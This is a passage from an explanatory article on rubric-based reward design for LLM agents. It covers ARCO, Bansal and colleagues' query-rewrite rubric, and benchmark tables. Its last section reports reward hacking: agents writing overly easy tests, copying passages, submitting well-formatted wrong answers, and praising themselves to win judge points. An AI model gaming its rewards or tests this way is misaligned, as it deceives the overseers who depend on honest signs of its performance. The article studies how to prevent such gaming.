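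Removing the judge prevents flattery and self-praise from earning points, but the rubric can still have gaps. A check that the airline's system accepted a cancellation would also pass if the agent cancelled the wrong booking. In the search tasks, TRCA can credit an agent for submitting an answer in the right format even if the answer is wrong. The reward still includes the final outcome, which should limit how much an agent gains from such credit. Success on training and held-out tasks rose together, but the paper doesn't plot the rubric reward beside them, so an agent could still have earned some undeserved credit.

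### Step scores that must add up to the outcome

*ARCO* keeps a model as the scorer but holds it to the final result. Its agents answer questions that take several searches, such as when the university that employed a certain professor was founded. For every search or answer, a second model writes three criteria and scores the step from −1 to 1. That model trains alongside the agent, and part of its training is to make this quantity small:

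$$\Big(\sum_t s_t - R\Big)^2$$

Here $s_t$ is the score of step $t$, and $R$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The step scores should therefore add up to 1 in a successful attempt and 0 in a failed one.

The agent's credit for a step is the sum of that step's score and all later ones, compared with the average for steps at the same stage. Before that comparison, two searches and a correct answer that score 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 get credits of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4. A failed attempt that begins with the same search might score 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2. Its credits would be 0, −0.3 and −0.2, so the first search gets no credit and the second gets most of the blame. If the scores always added up exactly to the outcome, the first step's credit would equal the outcome, and the rubric would affect only how the method divides credit among later steps.

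This arrangement works against judge error. If the agent learns to write searches that the scorer overrates, its failed attempts will have totals above 0, and the next update will push those scores down. But the arrangement needs a known right answer, which most rubric training lacks.

The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers. The test used 500 questions each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two datasets whose questions require combining several facts.

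| Reward | HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation training only) | 35.4 | 28.0 | 60.8 |
| Outcome only (Search-R1) | 39.4 | 34.6 | 63.4 |
| Fixed rubric for the whole attempt | 38.0 | 29.6 | 61.4 |
| Changing rubric for the whole attempt | 32.2 | 28.8 | 61.0 |
| Step scores without a rubric | 39.8 | 35.2 | 62.4 |
| Step scores, same three criteria throughout | 38.0 | 35.0 | 63.8 |
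| ARCO | 42.8 | 36.4 | 65.2 |

Rubrics for whole attempts did worse than rewarding correct answers. The changing rubric, which uses the method of Shao and colleagues, even left one agent below its starting point. It may still work well for writing research reports, the task it was designed for. A reward for correct answers has an obvious advantage when a program can check the answer and the test counts correct answers.

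Of these agent experiments, the one in the fifth row comes closest to comparing rubric-based and holistic judging of steps under training. Without written criteria, the scorer scored each step directly. Adding criteria specific to each step raised accuracy by 3.0, 1.2 and 2.8 points, or 15, 6 and 14 questions out of 500. Using the same three criteria for every step did worse than using no criteria on HotpotQA but better on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Generic rubrics gave similarly mixed results with written answers.

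This is modest evidence for step rubrics, and it comes from a special case. Both scorers learned from the final outcomes, whereas the judges in most rubric training stay fixed and have no answer key. ARCO also reports the best version of each agent from its run, which would hide a later decline. None of these agent experiments can show which kind of step judging holds up better under sustained pressure. That would require training one policy on step scores from a rubric and another on the same judge's overall step scores, running both for a long time, and tracking an independent measure of quality throughout.

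ARCO's criteria were also only partly specific to the steps they were written for. Given only the criteria and four actions from the same attempt, GPT-4o-mini identified the right action in 42% to 55% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy on HotpotQA was highest with three criteria, and a list of nine still covered only about three different themes.

### An expert's rubric for one kind of action

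Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested a rubric on one action, rewriting a user's question into a better search query. Experts at the investment company Vanguard graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned those explanations into four weighted criteria: a rewrite should keep the meaning, keep the important names and numbers, make the query more specific, and be cleanly written. A judge scored each rewrite on these criteria, and the reward combined that score with a measure of how well the search worked.

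Bansal and colleagues present the mixed reward as a cure for the silence of yes-or-no rewards. If each of $G$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that they all succeed or all fail is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If an agent has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, all eight attempts in a group fail about 43% of the time, and GRPO learns nothing from those groups. In tests, a reward based only on whether the agent found the right passage gave a usable signal in 6.5% of groups. A graded search score raised this to 41.4%, and adding the rubric raised it to about 44%. Most of the extra signal therefore came from grading the search results more finely, which needs no rubric.

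The rubric improved what the policy learned. After training on the search score alone, a correct passage appeared among the top three results for 71.9% of questions, no better than with the user's original wording. Adding the rubric raised the share to 73.6–74.0%, whether the rubric made up 15%, 30% or 45% of the reward. Training on the yes-or-no reward lowered the share to 68.0%.

Two judges that had no part in training and saw no rubric also gave the final answers higher scores, averaging about 0.755 out of 1, up from 0.743. The gain therefore probably didn't come only from tailoring answers to the training judge. However, the search score used known correct answers, so the experiment relied on an answer key more than the paper's title suggests. The policy also takes only one action before the search, so the study can't show how credit should be divided across a long series of steps.

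### Agents that met the items and missed the task

Examples among agents include writing overly easy tests, as in the MONA experiments, and copying retrieved passages, which DR Tulu's negative items are meant to suppress.

The best measurements of this problem still come from written answers. When the judge in *OPD Before RL* had to quote evidence while regrading the self-praising policy's answers, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The stricter instructions may explain some of that drop, since honest answers can also lose points when the judge has to find a quotation for everything. Mahmoud and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that rubric-based training still lacked a systematic account of reward hacking, and they set out to provide one with experiments on single answers.

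Developers can often require proof that an agent's work succeeded. Chen and colleagues describe StitchCUDA, a system for writing programs that run on graphics processors. It combines a rubric with a reward based on running the code, so a program that looks right on the rubric but doesn't work gains nothing overall.

In the flight example, suppose the airline scores whole conversations and multiplies the rubric score by 1 if the final database is right and by 0 if it is wrong. An agent that meets every rubric item but picks one of the two bookings at random would score 0.5 on average. An agent that asks which booking to keep, quotes the refund rule, gets confirmation and cancels the other would score 1 every time. Training would then favour asking, even though the rubric has no item for it.
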